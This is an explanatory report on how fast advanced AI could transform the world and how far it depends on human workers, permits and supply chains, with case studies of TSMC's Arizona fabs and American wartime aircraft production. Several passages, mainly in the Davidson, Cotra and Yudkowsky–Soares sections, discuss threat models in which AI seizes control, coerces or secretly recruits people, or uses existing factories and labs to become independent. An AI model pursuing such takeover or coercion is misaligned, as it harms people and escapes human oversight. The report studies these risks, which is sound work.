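# Does rapid AI deployment depend on human labour, trust and institutions?

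## What a fast takeoff would still need from people

In the study of artificial intelligence, "takeoff" means the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Most of the disagreement is about how long this would take. An AI system that can do the work of AI researchers could help design a better system, which could then help design an even better one. Some forecasters think this process could take only months, while others expect decades. Many writers call a takeoff "fast" only if it lasts days, weeks or months, but here the term also covers one that lasts a few years. The textbook chapter *Takeoff* distinguishes "takeoff speed", the pace of change after advanced AI arrives, from "timelines", the wait until it arrives.

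Every AI system runs on chips in a building that draws electricity. Miners, chip-plant technicians, builders and power-station crews supply the chips, buildings and electricity, and public offices decide where facilities may be built. If AI systems became far more capable within months, these people would still hold their jobs, and much would depend on whether they kept doing them. Human cooperation here means the work, knowledge, permission and acceptance that people supply and could withhold.

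The term "slow takeoff" confuses newcomers because in older debates it often meant a smooth takeoff, without a sudden jump. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, an essay from the forum LessWrong, argues that a smooth takeoff may well finish at an earlier date, because AI would be helping with AI development throughout.

### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

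Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), written for the funder Open Philanthropy, distinguishes capability takeoff, the rise in what AI systems can do, from impact takeoff, the rise in their effects on the world. Davidson mainly measures capability takeoff by the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, weighting each task by what people earned from it in 2020. He measures impact takeoff using gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces, for example by how long annual GDP growth takes to rise from 5% to 20%.

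Capability takeoff and impact takeoff can happen at different speeds. If AI surpasses human ability within a year, but regulations and safety concerns keep it out of most workplaces and ease only gradually over several decades, capability takeoff is fast and impact takeoff is slow. Patients might then wait twenty years for a diagnosis that AI could have given them in the first year. Davidson also describes the reverse case, in which impact takeoff is faster than capability takeoff. In that case, rules hold AI's economic effect near zero until a system with aims its makers never intended seizes control by force.

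Davidson thinks impact takeoff is probably more important than capability takeoff, and harder to forecast. His impact figures leave out various possible delays, so they are little help in estimating how long adoption or approval might take. The capability measure also assumes some human effort. A task counts as one that AI could "readily" automate if organisations that made it a priority could profitably rearrange their work for it within a year, whether or not they would do so in practice.

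His model does include one physical limit. If machinery, buildings and technology stay fixed while the supply of AI thinking grows without end, GDP rises only about fourfold, because thinking can't replace physical inputs such as the materials in a house. That is still a large increase, and the exact number depends on the model's assumptions. But getting past any such ceiling requires better technology or more equipment, and for now people build the equipment.

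Scott Alexander, who worked on the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, makes a similar distinction in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025). Some bottlenecks slow AI progress itself, chiefly the supply of computing power. Others, such as the time it takes to build a factory, slow the automation of everything else. The scenario's forecasters think AI researchers could overcome much of the first kind of bottleneck by using existing computers better, and so reach superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans at almost any mental task) in about a year. The result would be "a data center full of superintelligences in a world which is otherwise unchanged", and what happened next would depend heavily on the people outside it.

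### Who does the work in late 2026

At the leading laboratories, AI already does much of the software work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that as of May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* cautions more generally that nobody knows how to convert a share of code into a speed-up.

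People at Anthropic mostly set goals and judge results. In one experiment, the company gave a team of Claude agents an open research problem, whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

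METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether this makes AI itself improve faster. METR is an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems. As Lorica (2026) summarises the assessment in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate of the pace is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a separate evaluation before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's newest models, METR (2026) was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the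 model could fully automate AI research and development.

Google's account of how much AI speeds up its research has shifted. In October, its model safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, and found that humans remained involved even where parts of the work had become automatic. By the end of November, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026). The two statements are hard to reconcile on speed, but both describe a continuing role for people, since Kavukcuoglu said that human oversight would stay.

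At Anthropic, Claude already produces code faster than people can review it, so review has become the bottleneck. Computer engineers call the general rule Amdahl's law: the parts of a job that do not speed up limit how much faster the whole job can get. If writing code takes nine days of a ten-day job and review takes one, even instant writing would make the job only ten times faster.

The parts that have not sped up are much larger outside the laboratory. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its latest model designed three working electronic devices from scratch, but the chips that model runs on come from plants that people staff. People also build the data centres, run the power stations, license both and approve the contracts.

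### Labour, know-how, permission and acceptance

A new data centre, a warehouse full of computers on farmland at the edge of a town, needs physical labour from electricians, who pull the cable and connect the heavy switchgear. It also needs tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers have never written down. The engineer who starts up the cooling system may recognise from the sound of a pump that there is air in the pipes, having heard it at other sites. The data centre needs permission too, through permits, contracts and laws. The county has to approve the use of the land, and the electricity company has to sign a connection agreement. Finally, it needs acceptance from neighbours who put up with the noise of the fans and from customers willing to hand over their data.

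Workers usually supply both physical labour and tacit knowledge, but the two raise different problems for a machine. Davidson's definition of a cognitive task includes how a plumber interprets the sights and sounds of a fault, chooses a plan and decides what to do from second to second. A sufficiently able AI could in principle do all of that, but it would still lack the hands to do the repair. It would also have to learn what the plumber knows, much of which isn't written in any manual.

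Permission and acceptance are easy to confuse because the lack of either can stop a project. A specific office or company can give permission on a given day, but no single body can grant acceptance. A county board may approve a data centre and lose the next election over it. A legal service may go unused because customers do not trust it, meaning they are unwilling to rely on it without checking each thing it does.

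People and institutions do not move at the speed of software. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), point out that speeding up technology has the same effect as slowing down everything that does not accelerate with it. They imagine all the technological change of 1925 to 2025 happening while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Many institutions also follow fixed calendars. Anthropic observes, for example, that more intelligence does not bring an election forward. AI could still shorten some processes, such as by drafting a permit application overnight, but the hearing would take place on the date the county had set.

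### Needed, obtainable, replaceable

People arguing about fast takeoff often conflate three questions: whether it would need human cooperation at all, whether that cooperation could come quickly, and how long it would be before machines could do without it.

The answers differ even within the same data centre. Builders today need electricians, and will until robots have good enough hands to replace them. High wages might bring a crew to this site within weeks, though perhaps by taking it from another site, and training new electricians takes years. The county's permit could in principle arrive in a week if the board were keen, but no robot can replace it. The developer will need the permit for as long as the county can enforce the law, and could avoid it only if the law were changed or by breaking it.

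Takeoff could be fast even though people run the power stations, because they might be glad to keep running them, for wages or out of habit, without thinking about AI at all. People would still matter even if a superintelligence could talk them into nearly anything, because it would be persuading them to get something it needed.

In Alexander's account of *AI 2027*, the superintelligences ask for money, government support and factories, and the forecasters predict that they get all three. Investors, officials and company owners would have to provide these, and the early factories might be existing car plants with human workers. The forecast is therefore that people would cooperate quickly, and it still depends on their cooperation until the robots arrive. Alexander is sceptical of the forecasters' view that converting industry might take a single year.

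Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for the extreme case of AI replacing people, in which AI systems have enough machinery to maintain and copy themselves if every human vanished.

### Doubling times and production multipliers

Past production records provide some evidence of how fast factories, robots or power plants could multiply, and two measures can be used to compare industries. The annual production multiplier is one year's output divided by the previous year's. A plant that made 1,000 machines last year and 2,800 this year has a multiplier of 2.8. The doubling time is how long output takes to double at its current growth rate. For steady growth with a multiplier *m*, the doubling time in months is 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln *m*, where ln is the natural logarithm. If *m* is 2.8, the doubling time is 12 × 0.693 ÷ 1.030, or about 8 months.

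| Annual multiplier | Doubling time | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.03 | 23 years | 1.09 times |
| 1.2 | 3.8 years | 1.7 times |
| 2 | 12 months | 8 times |
| 2.8 | 8 months | 22 times |
| 4 | 6 months | 64 times |

The top row roughly matches the world economy's recent growth. In the historical series Davidson uses, the fastest doubling of world output took 15 years, ending in 1977, which is an annual multiplier of about 1.05. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, defined slow takeoff as world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In that case, people would have several years of unusually fast growth as a warning.

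Single industries can grow far faster than whole economies, partly because they can draw workers and materials from other industries and can start from almost nothing. A factory that makes ten machines in its first year and a thousand in its second has a multiplier of 100, but it is unlikely to make 100,000 in its third. A high multiplier is more significant when the industry was already large and when it is sustained.

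### The main positions

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that if the present speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. *AI 2027* adds that superintelligence would then win over enough people to convert industry faster than in the Second World War. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century of technological progress in less than a decade, probably leading to an industrial explosion in which automated factories build more automated factories, while human decision-making struggles to keep up. Anthropic expects bottlenecks elsewhere to set the pace that most people feel, even if AI comes to improve itself at the speed of its computers. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold that diffusion, the spread of a working technology into general use, will determine how fast AI changes the world,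 much as it did for electricity.

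## How many people the AI supply chain needs

AI models run on chips whose supply chain includes mines, chemical works, factories and warehouses. Globaia's interactive map, *Machine Intelligence Infrastructure*, traces this chain through 13 countries and more than 60 companies, and marks about 400 real sites. People still run these sites. Some forecasters think it may take less than ten years before machines could run the whole chain alone, while others think it may take fifty or more.

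### From the quartz mine to the power station

The chain starts with very pure quartz. Two mines at Spruce Pine, North Carolina, supply 70–90% of the quartz pure enough for the chip industry, according to The Machine Behind AI, an online book with no named author. Miners dig out the rock, and plant workers crush and clean it. Wafer makers melt silicon in crucibles made of this quartz, draw it out as a single large crystal and saw the crystal into thin discs called wafers. Technicians tend the furnaces and reject flawed crystals.

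A chip plant, or "fab", then builds circuits on the wafers layer by layer. The most advanced fabs print the circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. ASML gets its optics from the German firm Zeiss, which depends on special glass from another German firm, Schott. A strike in that region could halt production of the machines worldwide.

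Machines do most of the routine work in a fab, while engineers and technicians keep them running day and night and adjust them when chips come out faulty. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that dominates advanced chipmaking, has more than 83,000 employees, 87% of them in Taiwan (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025, *TSMC Overseas Fabs*). At least 189 semiconductor companies share the science park around its headquarters. One TSMC executive says its Taiwanese plants can get anything they need within an hour.

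Building fabs takes more people than running them. TSMC expects its first three fabs in Phoenix, Arizona, to employ 6,000 people directly, or about 2,000 each. *Trump to break ground on massive Arizona chip plant expansion* (Cirrone, 2026) reports that between 12,000 and 15,000 construction workers were expanding the Phoenix site in November 2026. An AI population that only had to keep existing fabs running would therefore need far less labour than one trying to grow.

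At the data centre, technicians replace failed servers and maintain the cooling. Power-station operators and line workers keep it supplied with electricity. The consultancy PwC reports in *The real risk to the AI economy* that the average American line worker is 52 and a full apprenticeship takes four years, while a typical large cloud company wants power within 18 months.

### Cotra's test for self-sufficient AI

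*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) describes what AI systems would have to do to pass its test, which is to keep copying themselves without any of these people. At first they would only have to avoid shutting down, which would require robots to repair the power supply, the chips and the buildings around them. Some growth could come from software alone, because a smaller or more efficient model leaves room for more copies on the same hardware. After that, the AI systems would have to mine quartz, make wafers and chips, put up buildings and add power stations. Eventually they would need substitutes for materials that ran short, and defences against the heat and pollution from their own factories.

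A very capable AI could still fail the test. If people were still maintaining the power stations on the day they died, the AI might not manage to build repair robots before the grid failed. Cotra is happy for the test to depend on deployment because she expects deployment to follow closely behind ability. In Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter she edits, she doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. She argues that the industry is not a heavily regulated consumer business, and that AI companies could take over the work of suppliers that automate too slowly. Her argument is more convincing for chip designers than for mines and electricity grids, whose owners need permits for much of what they build.

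Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten, by early 2036.

In a later Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra set out three thresholds for how much an industry depends on people. An industry reaches *adequacy* when machines could produce at least something without any people. It reaches *parity* when losing the AI systems would slow it more than losing all the people. It reaches *supremacy* when removing the people would increase output. Chess has already reached supremacy, since a human partner makes a computer play worse.

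Farming has not even reached adequacy. Output would fall to zero without people to run the tractors, and would probably fall by well over 90% without the machines. The two losses add up to more than 100% because people and machines depend on each other.

Suppose that people and AI together make 1,000 AI servers a day. If AI could still make five a day without any people, production would have reached adequacy. At parity, output might fall to 600 without the people and to 500 without the AI. At supremacy, output would rise above 1,000 without the people. Adequacy is a slightly easier test than Cotra's original one, because five new servers a day would not sustain the AI population if ten a day wore out.

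Cotra applies the scale to AI research and to AI production, meaning the whole supply chain of chips, fabs, equipment makers and power plants. She would not be totally shocked if AI research had already reached adequacy. She expects parity there after perhaps another couple of years, and supremacy within a year of that. Production would reach these stages later. She expects that by then AI systems would need far less data than today's to learn skills such as mining or electrical engineering. The remaining work would mainly be installing AI in enough places and manufacturing enough machines for it to operate.

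### The debate with Timothy B. Lee

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, thinks this remaining work would take decades. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, he gives a median forecast of 50 years for self-sufficient AI. He puts the chance of it arriving within 20 years at less than 10%, and the chance that it never arrives at 10% or 20%.

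Lee's intuition comes from reporting on robots. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots made by Starship were delivering lunches. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee suspects that they needed too much maintenance for a business with thin margins, and he doesn't think any major invention was missing. Even once someone has a prototype with all the physical abilities of a person, he thinks it would take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired robots.

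Cotra and Lee also disagree about why humanoid robots are not yet very useful. Cotra leans towards blaming their AI. If she is right, better AI could make existing robot bodies much more useful quite suddenly. Lee puts more weight on the bodies, especially the hands, which lack the fine touch that lets a person pick something up without crushing it. He also worries about durability. A human body can work for decades, but a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out isn't worth buying, however good its software.

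Lee accepts that costs fall predictably once mass production begins, but he doesn't think anyone can predict reliability the same way. He also expects companies to keep choosing cheaper machines bolted to the floor, with a person to load and repair them. Such automation can do 95% or 99% of a job and still leave somebody employed.

Their disagreement over numbers comes from the remaining 1%. Cotra suggested that an AI population might one day get by with millions of robots and only thousands of people, who would do the odd jobs robots couldn't. Lee rejected this because the odd jobs are spread out. If the AI systems need a material from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine when the robot gets stuck. Other people would have to climb telephone poles to replace cables, or crawl under floors to connect them. Automating 99% of the work of 20 million people would still leave enough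 work for 200,000, and in practice for more, since a worker in Chile can't also cover a substation in Texas.

Cotra guessed that today's AI depends on tens of millions of people, and Lee agreed, though neither had calculated the figure. TSMC's entire workforce is less than 1% of ten million, so almost everyone in the estimate must work elsewhere, for equipment makers, mines, utilities and their suppliers. The interviewer, Clara Collier, found it hard to say where the AI supply chain stops and the rest of the economy begins. A count that includes the farmers who feed the chip engineers would be much higher than one that stops at TSMC's direct suppliers. Cotra would like somebody to map the whole chain, work out how many people could die without affecting the AI systems, and track that number over time.

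Her reason is the risk of AI seizing power. AI systems that turned on humanity while they still relied on ten million workers would cut off their own power supply, and they could hardly threaten or recruit so many people in secret. Once they needed only thousands or hundreds of workers, a small group of coerced people or willing helpers might be enough. Lee's point about distance also applies here, since a thousand helpers in one city would be of little use if the last human jobs were scattered over several hundred sites.

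### Tacit knowledge and TSMC's move to Arizona

Lee's other main argument is about tacit knowledge. He imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry disappearing and leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity would quite possibly need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. An AI that had read every textbook would be in the same position.

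Cotra replies that companies could train AI systems on the Taiwanese workers' know-how while those workers are still there, and would have good reason to because the work is valuable. Cotra adds that AI may become so good at learning in general that it could start from the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee questioned how much money automating a fab would make, since most of the routine tasks are probably automated already and the owner would save only some salaries. Cotra answered that the profit would come from building more fabs, because TSMC is not expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects. Lee agreed that more fabs would be profitable but suspected that the difficulty of transferring expertise might be what limits their construction.

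TSMC has come close to testing this by trying to reproduce its Taiwanese plants in the United States. Its first attempt, a joint venture in Washington State called WaferTech, began in 1996. Patel and colleagues recount that TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, expected costs close to those in Taiwan and later called that expectation "extremely naive". Operations took four years to stabilise, and profit margins on identical products stayed 20–25% lower than in Taiwan.

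The Arizona project dates from 2020. In December 2022, TSMC planned to start production at the first fab in 2024 and at the second in 2026 (TSMC, 2022). The table compares these plans with what had happened by early December 2026.

| Fab | Plan in December 2022 | Later targets | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2024 | 2025 | In volume production since late 2024 |
| Second | 2026 | 2028, then late 2027 | Built, with equipment going in |
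| Third | None given | By the end of the decade | Equipment due from September 2027 |
| Fifth | None given | None announced | Construction began on 4 December |

In July 2023, TSMC postponed the first fab to 2025, saying it could not find enough skilled workers to install the equipment. Fortune (2023) reported that the company was seeking visas for about 500 Taiwanese engineers while 12,000 people were already working on the site each day.

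The Arizona Building and Construction Trades Council, a group of unions with more than 15,000 members, took offence. Its leader replied that Arizona workers had been building fabs for Intel for 40 years, that the unions had supplied all the hours of work TSMC asked for, and that TSMC had never named the skills the workers supposedly lacked. According to Tom's Hardware's *AZ Union Fires Back at TSMC's 'Offensive' Claims of Unskilled U.S. Workers*, the unions saw the delay as an excuse to import cheaper labour. TSMC's failure to name the skills doesn't settle whether it was right, because tacit knowledge is hard to list, and both sides had money at stake.

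TSMC and the Arizona Building and Construction Trades Council (AZBTC) settled in December 2023. GPEC's *TSMC Arizona, AZBTC agree to workforce partnership* (2023) describes a deal on training, safety, communication and staffing. Union members made up about a quarter of the construction workforce at the time, according to BNN Bloomberg, so the council could have seriously disrupted the project if the talks had failed.

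TSMC also brought in Taiwanese staff to help run the plant. Tom's Hardware reported that at one stage about half of the plant's 2,200 employees had come from Taiwan. By May 2025 it had 3,000 employees, more than half of them American hires. Axios' *Inside TSMC's cultural shift in Arizona* (2025) says that most of the Taiwanese were there temporarily to train new staff. The two groups did not always get on. Thirteen former employees sued, alleging that the company gave Asian and Taiwanese workers more opportunities than local ones.

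Permits also delayed TSMC's US factory. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in January 2025 that every step needed a permit and that the factory had taken at least twice as long to build as one in Taiwan. Taiwan sets a maximum time for some permit decisions. Where no regulations for chip plants existed, TSMC paid experts to work with the local government on new ones. "We ended up establishing 18,000 rules", Wei said, at a cost of $35 million. Reuters' *TSMC's US plant unlikely to get latest chip tech before Taiwan* (2025) also reports that half of the construction workers came from Texas, and that TSMC was shipping sulphuric acid across the Pacific because American supplies cost five times as much.

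The first fab then worked very well. In October 2024, the head of TSMC Arizona said its early yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, was about four percentage points higher than at comparable Taiwanese fabs. Patel and colleagues give two reasons for caution. Taiwanese engineers had already spent more than two years perfecting the manufacturing process before it went to Arizona. Arizona was also making mostly small chips of around 100 square millimetres, whereas TSMC's plant in Tainan was making Nvidia processors close to 800.

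Small chips have higher yields because each one is less likely to contain a defect. If defects land at random, with an average of *D* per square centimetre, the share of chips of area *A* with no defects is e^(−*DA*). For illustration, if there were one defect per ten square centimetres, about 90% of the small chips would work but only 45% of the large ones. A four-point lead in yield is therefore weak evidence of whether Arizona's workers are as good as Taiwan's.

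TSMC runs its own gas systems in Taiwan, but its Arizona fab gets its gases from an outside company, Linde. In 2025 a failure at Linde's plant sent impure gas into the fab and ruined wafers worth millions of dollars. The Arizona business still made a profit of $514 million that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC allocates $20 billion to Arizona expansion*.

The second fab is behind its original schedule but now ahead of its revised one. In January 2026 TSMC brought production forward from 2028 to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). In October it narrowed the target to the third quarter of 2027, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese account of the company's earnings call. Production starts long after a building is finished because TSMC has to install the equipment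 and get it to produce working chips consistently, and each customer has to test its own designs on the new line, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

Taiwanese staff are still important to TSMC's Arizona project. More than 1,000 engineers were nearing the end of three-year postings in May 2026, and the local supply of experienced people was limited, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Flags Four Key Challenges in Arizona Buildout* (2026). A new $100,000 US fee on many skilled-worker visas makes replacements more expensive. TSMC has nearly 25 construction projects under way worldwide, so its other sites need experienced engineers too. The full Arizona campus would eventually employ more than 18,000 people, according to Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026).

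TSMC's experience in Arizona partly supports Lee's argument. The company owned all the manuals and had plenty of money, but it still flew in more than a thousand people to teach. The knowledge did transfer, though, in a few years rather than decades, which is enough to support Cotra's first reply. In Lee's thought experiment no teachers are left, and Arizona provides no evidence about learning without them. Much of the delay also came from permits, construction labour and missing suppliers, which even an AI with perfect knowledge of chipmaking would have had to deal with.

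### Relying on people until machines can replace them

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think that a hostile superintelligence could use the human economy for as long as it needed to. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, on the book's website, points out that computers, factories and industrial machines already exist. A superintelligence could take control of some of them and use existing robots to build better robot factories. It could also develop its own biotechnology using existing DNA-synthesis laboratories, which make genetic material to order. It would stop needing human labour only at the end of this process.

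Yudkowsky and Soares also think numbers would be no obstacle for an AI. A person takes decades to raise and train, while a company can copy a trained AI onto as many computers as it has. They estimate that about 200,000 copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running at any one time in August 2025. They add that humans built a technological civilisation from nothing, while a superintelligence would start with the factories humans have already built.

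If they are right, AI's dependence on tens of millions of people matters much less. Cotra agrees with part of this. She thinks AI systems might take over the world, and keep control of it, while still relying on humans for important physical tasks. They might also become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people, perhaps in secret. Her test is for when AI could survive without humanity, and AI could become dangerous well before then.

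The argument assumes that people keep working throughout the transition, either because they don't notice what is happening or because somebody pays or threatens them. It also assumes that controlling the machines is enough to make them work. Copying software takes minutes, but a copied AI can't change a worn bearing in a crane. As long as people load and repair the machines, they can stop work if they realise what the machines are for. The argument is strongest if the AI needs human labour only briefly, so it depends heavily on how long it would take to build a replacement for that labour.

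### A shortcut through biology or nanotechnology

Cotra, like Yudkowsky and Soares, allows for a route that avoids humanoid robots. She imagines superintelligent systems in a data centre directing people and robots in laboratory research until they produce tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. In her January essay, she suggests that AI might eventually run inside bacteria-like machines, which could replicate within hours using common elements such as carbon and oxygen. AIs running this way would not need Spruce Pine's quartz, ASML's machines or anyone's knowledge of how a fab works.

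Lee expects that a sufficiently intelligent AI would find a way to become self-sufficient, but thinks the new technology this requires might take decades to develop. He compares the problem with flight. Engineers can build aircraft that outdo birds in some respects, but they are nowhere close to building a machine with a bird's efficiency and its ability to land on a branch. Similarly, a human finger heals after a cut, and no factory makes anything comparable out of steel and plastic.

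Bacteria show that small machines can copy themselves quickly from ordinary materials, but not how long it would take to design new ones that could also run an AI. That depends on how far intelligence can replace experiments, which take time however fast the researcher thinks. Cotra is more confident than Lee that systems far more intelligent than the best humans would discover radically new technology quickly. During the research, people would still have to provide the electricity and supplies for the data centre and the laboratory.

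In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, Denain and Ho (2026) think it quite plausible that AI would improve very fast once it had automated AI research, but they object that almost nobody has worked out how hard particular technologies, such as molecular nanotechnology, would be to build. They propose detailed engineering studies with explicit assumptions about AI, such as a large number of systems that match human experts and work at human speed or a hundred times faster. If a billion expert-level AI systems could develop nanotechnology within a few years, more intelligent ones surely could too. Otherwise, anyone who still expected more intelligent systems to develop it that quickly would have to explain what the extra intelligence would add.

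## American war production, 1940 to 1944

*AI 2027* forecasts that superintelligence will outpace the American build-up in the Second World War. That build-up took nearly four years from the first major expansion order to peak output, and the country was at peace for the first nineteen months.

### Aircraft output by year

In May 1940, as Germany invaded France, President Franklin Roosevelt asked for 50,000 military aircraft. The economists Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets estimated that the country lacked the capacity to build them, as Ilzetzki recounts in *Learning by Necessity* (2023). In 1944 alone, American factories built nearly 100,000. The table uses figures from *The Production Record*, a chapter in the official history of the Army Air Forces (AAF), which bought most of the aircraft.

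| Year | Military aircraft | Annual multiplier | Airframe weight, million pounds | Annual multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 2,141 | – | – | – |
| 1940 | 6,028 | 2.8 | 24.6 | – |
| 1941 | 19,433 | 3.2 | 90.5 | 3.7 |
| 1942 | 47,836 | 2.5 | 314.8 | 3.5 |
| 1943 | 85,898 | 1.8 | 758.8 | 2.4 |
| 1944 | 96,318 | 1.1 | 1,101.1 | 1.5 |

Aircraft output grew fastest in 1941, but from a small base, and nearly half of that year's aircraft were trainers. Weight is a better measure than the number of planes, because the average plane became about three times as heavy between early 1941 and the end of 1944. By weight, output more than tripled in both 1941 and 1942, doubling every six or seven months. Production of heavy bombers, the AAF's top priority, increased later. Factories delivered 313 of them in 1941, 2,576 in 1942 and 16,045 in 1944. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain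 and Rivière, 2026) includes American fighter planes, with a wartime multiplier of 2.8, among the cases it uses to estimate how fast robot production could grow.

Despite this growth, factories fell far short of Roosevelt's January 1942 targets of 60,000 aircraft that year and 125,000 the next.

The aircraft industry was already expanding before May 1940 because Britain and France were ordering American aircraft and paying for new plants to build them. Smithsonian magazine's *300,000 Airplanes* gives 921 warplanes for 1939, against 2,141 in the table, probably because the lower figure leaves out exports. The early start helped aircraft firms compete for machine tools (the lathes, presses and milling machines that shape metal parts). In 1940, for the first time, they bought more of these than the car industry did.

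The head start was in plants, tools and designs, and most production still came after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. The economic historian Alexander Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, calculates that by then the United States had spent barely 5% of what it would spend on defence between 1940 and the end of the war, and that its factories had finished only one in twelve of the aircraft they would build in that period.

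The designs already under way probably mattered most. *The Production Record* follows twelve major combat planes from the start of design to the 500th delivery. The P-51 fighter was the quickest, at two years, while the B-29 bomber took about four. Engineers had begun work on all twelve before Pearl Harbor. If they had started the B-29 on the day of the attack and worked at the same pace, the 500th would have arrived around January 1946, after the war had ended.

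### Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run

Ford's Willow Run plant, near Ypsilanti, Michigan, was the most ambitious attempt to build aircraft the way Detroit built cars. Charles Sorensen, a Ford executive, promised that it would produce a four-engined B-24 Liberator bomber every hour.

*Chronology*, a timeline of Willow Run and wartime housing law, dates the Army's letters of intent to 21 February 1941. Ford broke ground on 18 April. The Washtenaw Voice (2021) reports that the first Ford-built bomber rolled out within 14 months of groundbreaking, or by June 1942. Ann Arbor District Library's *World's Largest Industrial Plant Drew Tens of Thousands to Willow Run* (1987) dates the first completed bomber to September 1942.

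Getting the plant to work properly then took longer than building it. Ford reached its target in April 1944, three years after breaking ground. Workers finished 453 aircraft in 468 working hours that month, according to *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, a history of the site by The Henry Ford museum. The plant ran two nine-hour shifts six days a week, so it made about 15 bombers per calendar day.

Ford blamed the delay mainly on design changes. Its methods depended on a fixed design, because workers stamped the parts using heavy metal dies cut to shape. The B-24 had 1,225,000 parts and needed more than 30,000 dies, as many as Ford would need for eight or nine changes of car model, according to the Ann Arbor District Library. The Army issued eight sets of design changes before the end of 1941 and kept making more after the plant opened, which sometimes halted production. Critics called the plant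 "Will it Run". Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated waste in war production, visited in April 1942 and February 1943 and was unimpressed by Ford's explanations.

Planes in the desert and the Arctic needed different equipment, so the AAF could not simply freeze its designs. Factories built a standard model, and workers at separate modification centres then added guns, armour, fuel tanks or radios. The first centre opened in January 1942. At their peak the centres employed more than 45,000 people, more than Ford needed at Willow Run. Some of the labour that mass production saved in the factory was therefore still needed at the centres, and figures for the hours needed to build a standard aircraft leave it out.

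Ford also had trouble keeping workers. It had put the plant among farms about 30 miles from Detroit, and Ford, the federal government and several local officials all assumed that people would commute. According to Michigan Tech, the planners had wanted a site far enough away to limit the unions' power, but Ford signed its first contract with the United Auto Workers that same summer. Turnover was high because workers kept finding better jobs in Detroit. Recruiters put up posters around the country offering thousands of jobs and single rooms in Ypsilanti for $5 a week. A large housing tract, Willow Village, eventually went up on nearby farmland. The plant came to employ more than 40,000 people, about 35% of them women at the peak.

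*The Production Record* notes that Ford got into production later than most other airframe makers and needed more help from the aircraft industry than it had expected. In 1944, though, its Willow Run plant produced 92.6 million pounds of airframes, more than half of what all of Germany produced. Ford was planning to raise output to 650 planes a month that September when the government cut its order because it now wanted B-29s. The plant had taken three years to reach full speed and stayed there for only a few months.

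### What converting a car plant meant

Ford's Willow Run was a new factory, not a converted car plant. The eleven largest aircraft firms delivered more than three quarters of wartime aircraft output, while Ford, Goodyear and a division of General Motors together delivered about 8%.

Car companies contributed far more by making engines. Buick, Chevrolet, Ford, Packard, Studebaker and others built them under licence from the established manufacturers, and the figures in *The Production Record* imply that they made about 43% of all American military aircraft engines. Pratt & Whitney relied heavily on licensees, while its rival Wright preferred to open and run its own branch plants. Wright made more engine horsepower until 1941, but Pratt & Whitney and its licensees were well ahead for the rest of the war.

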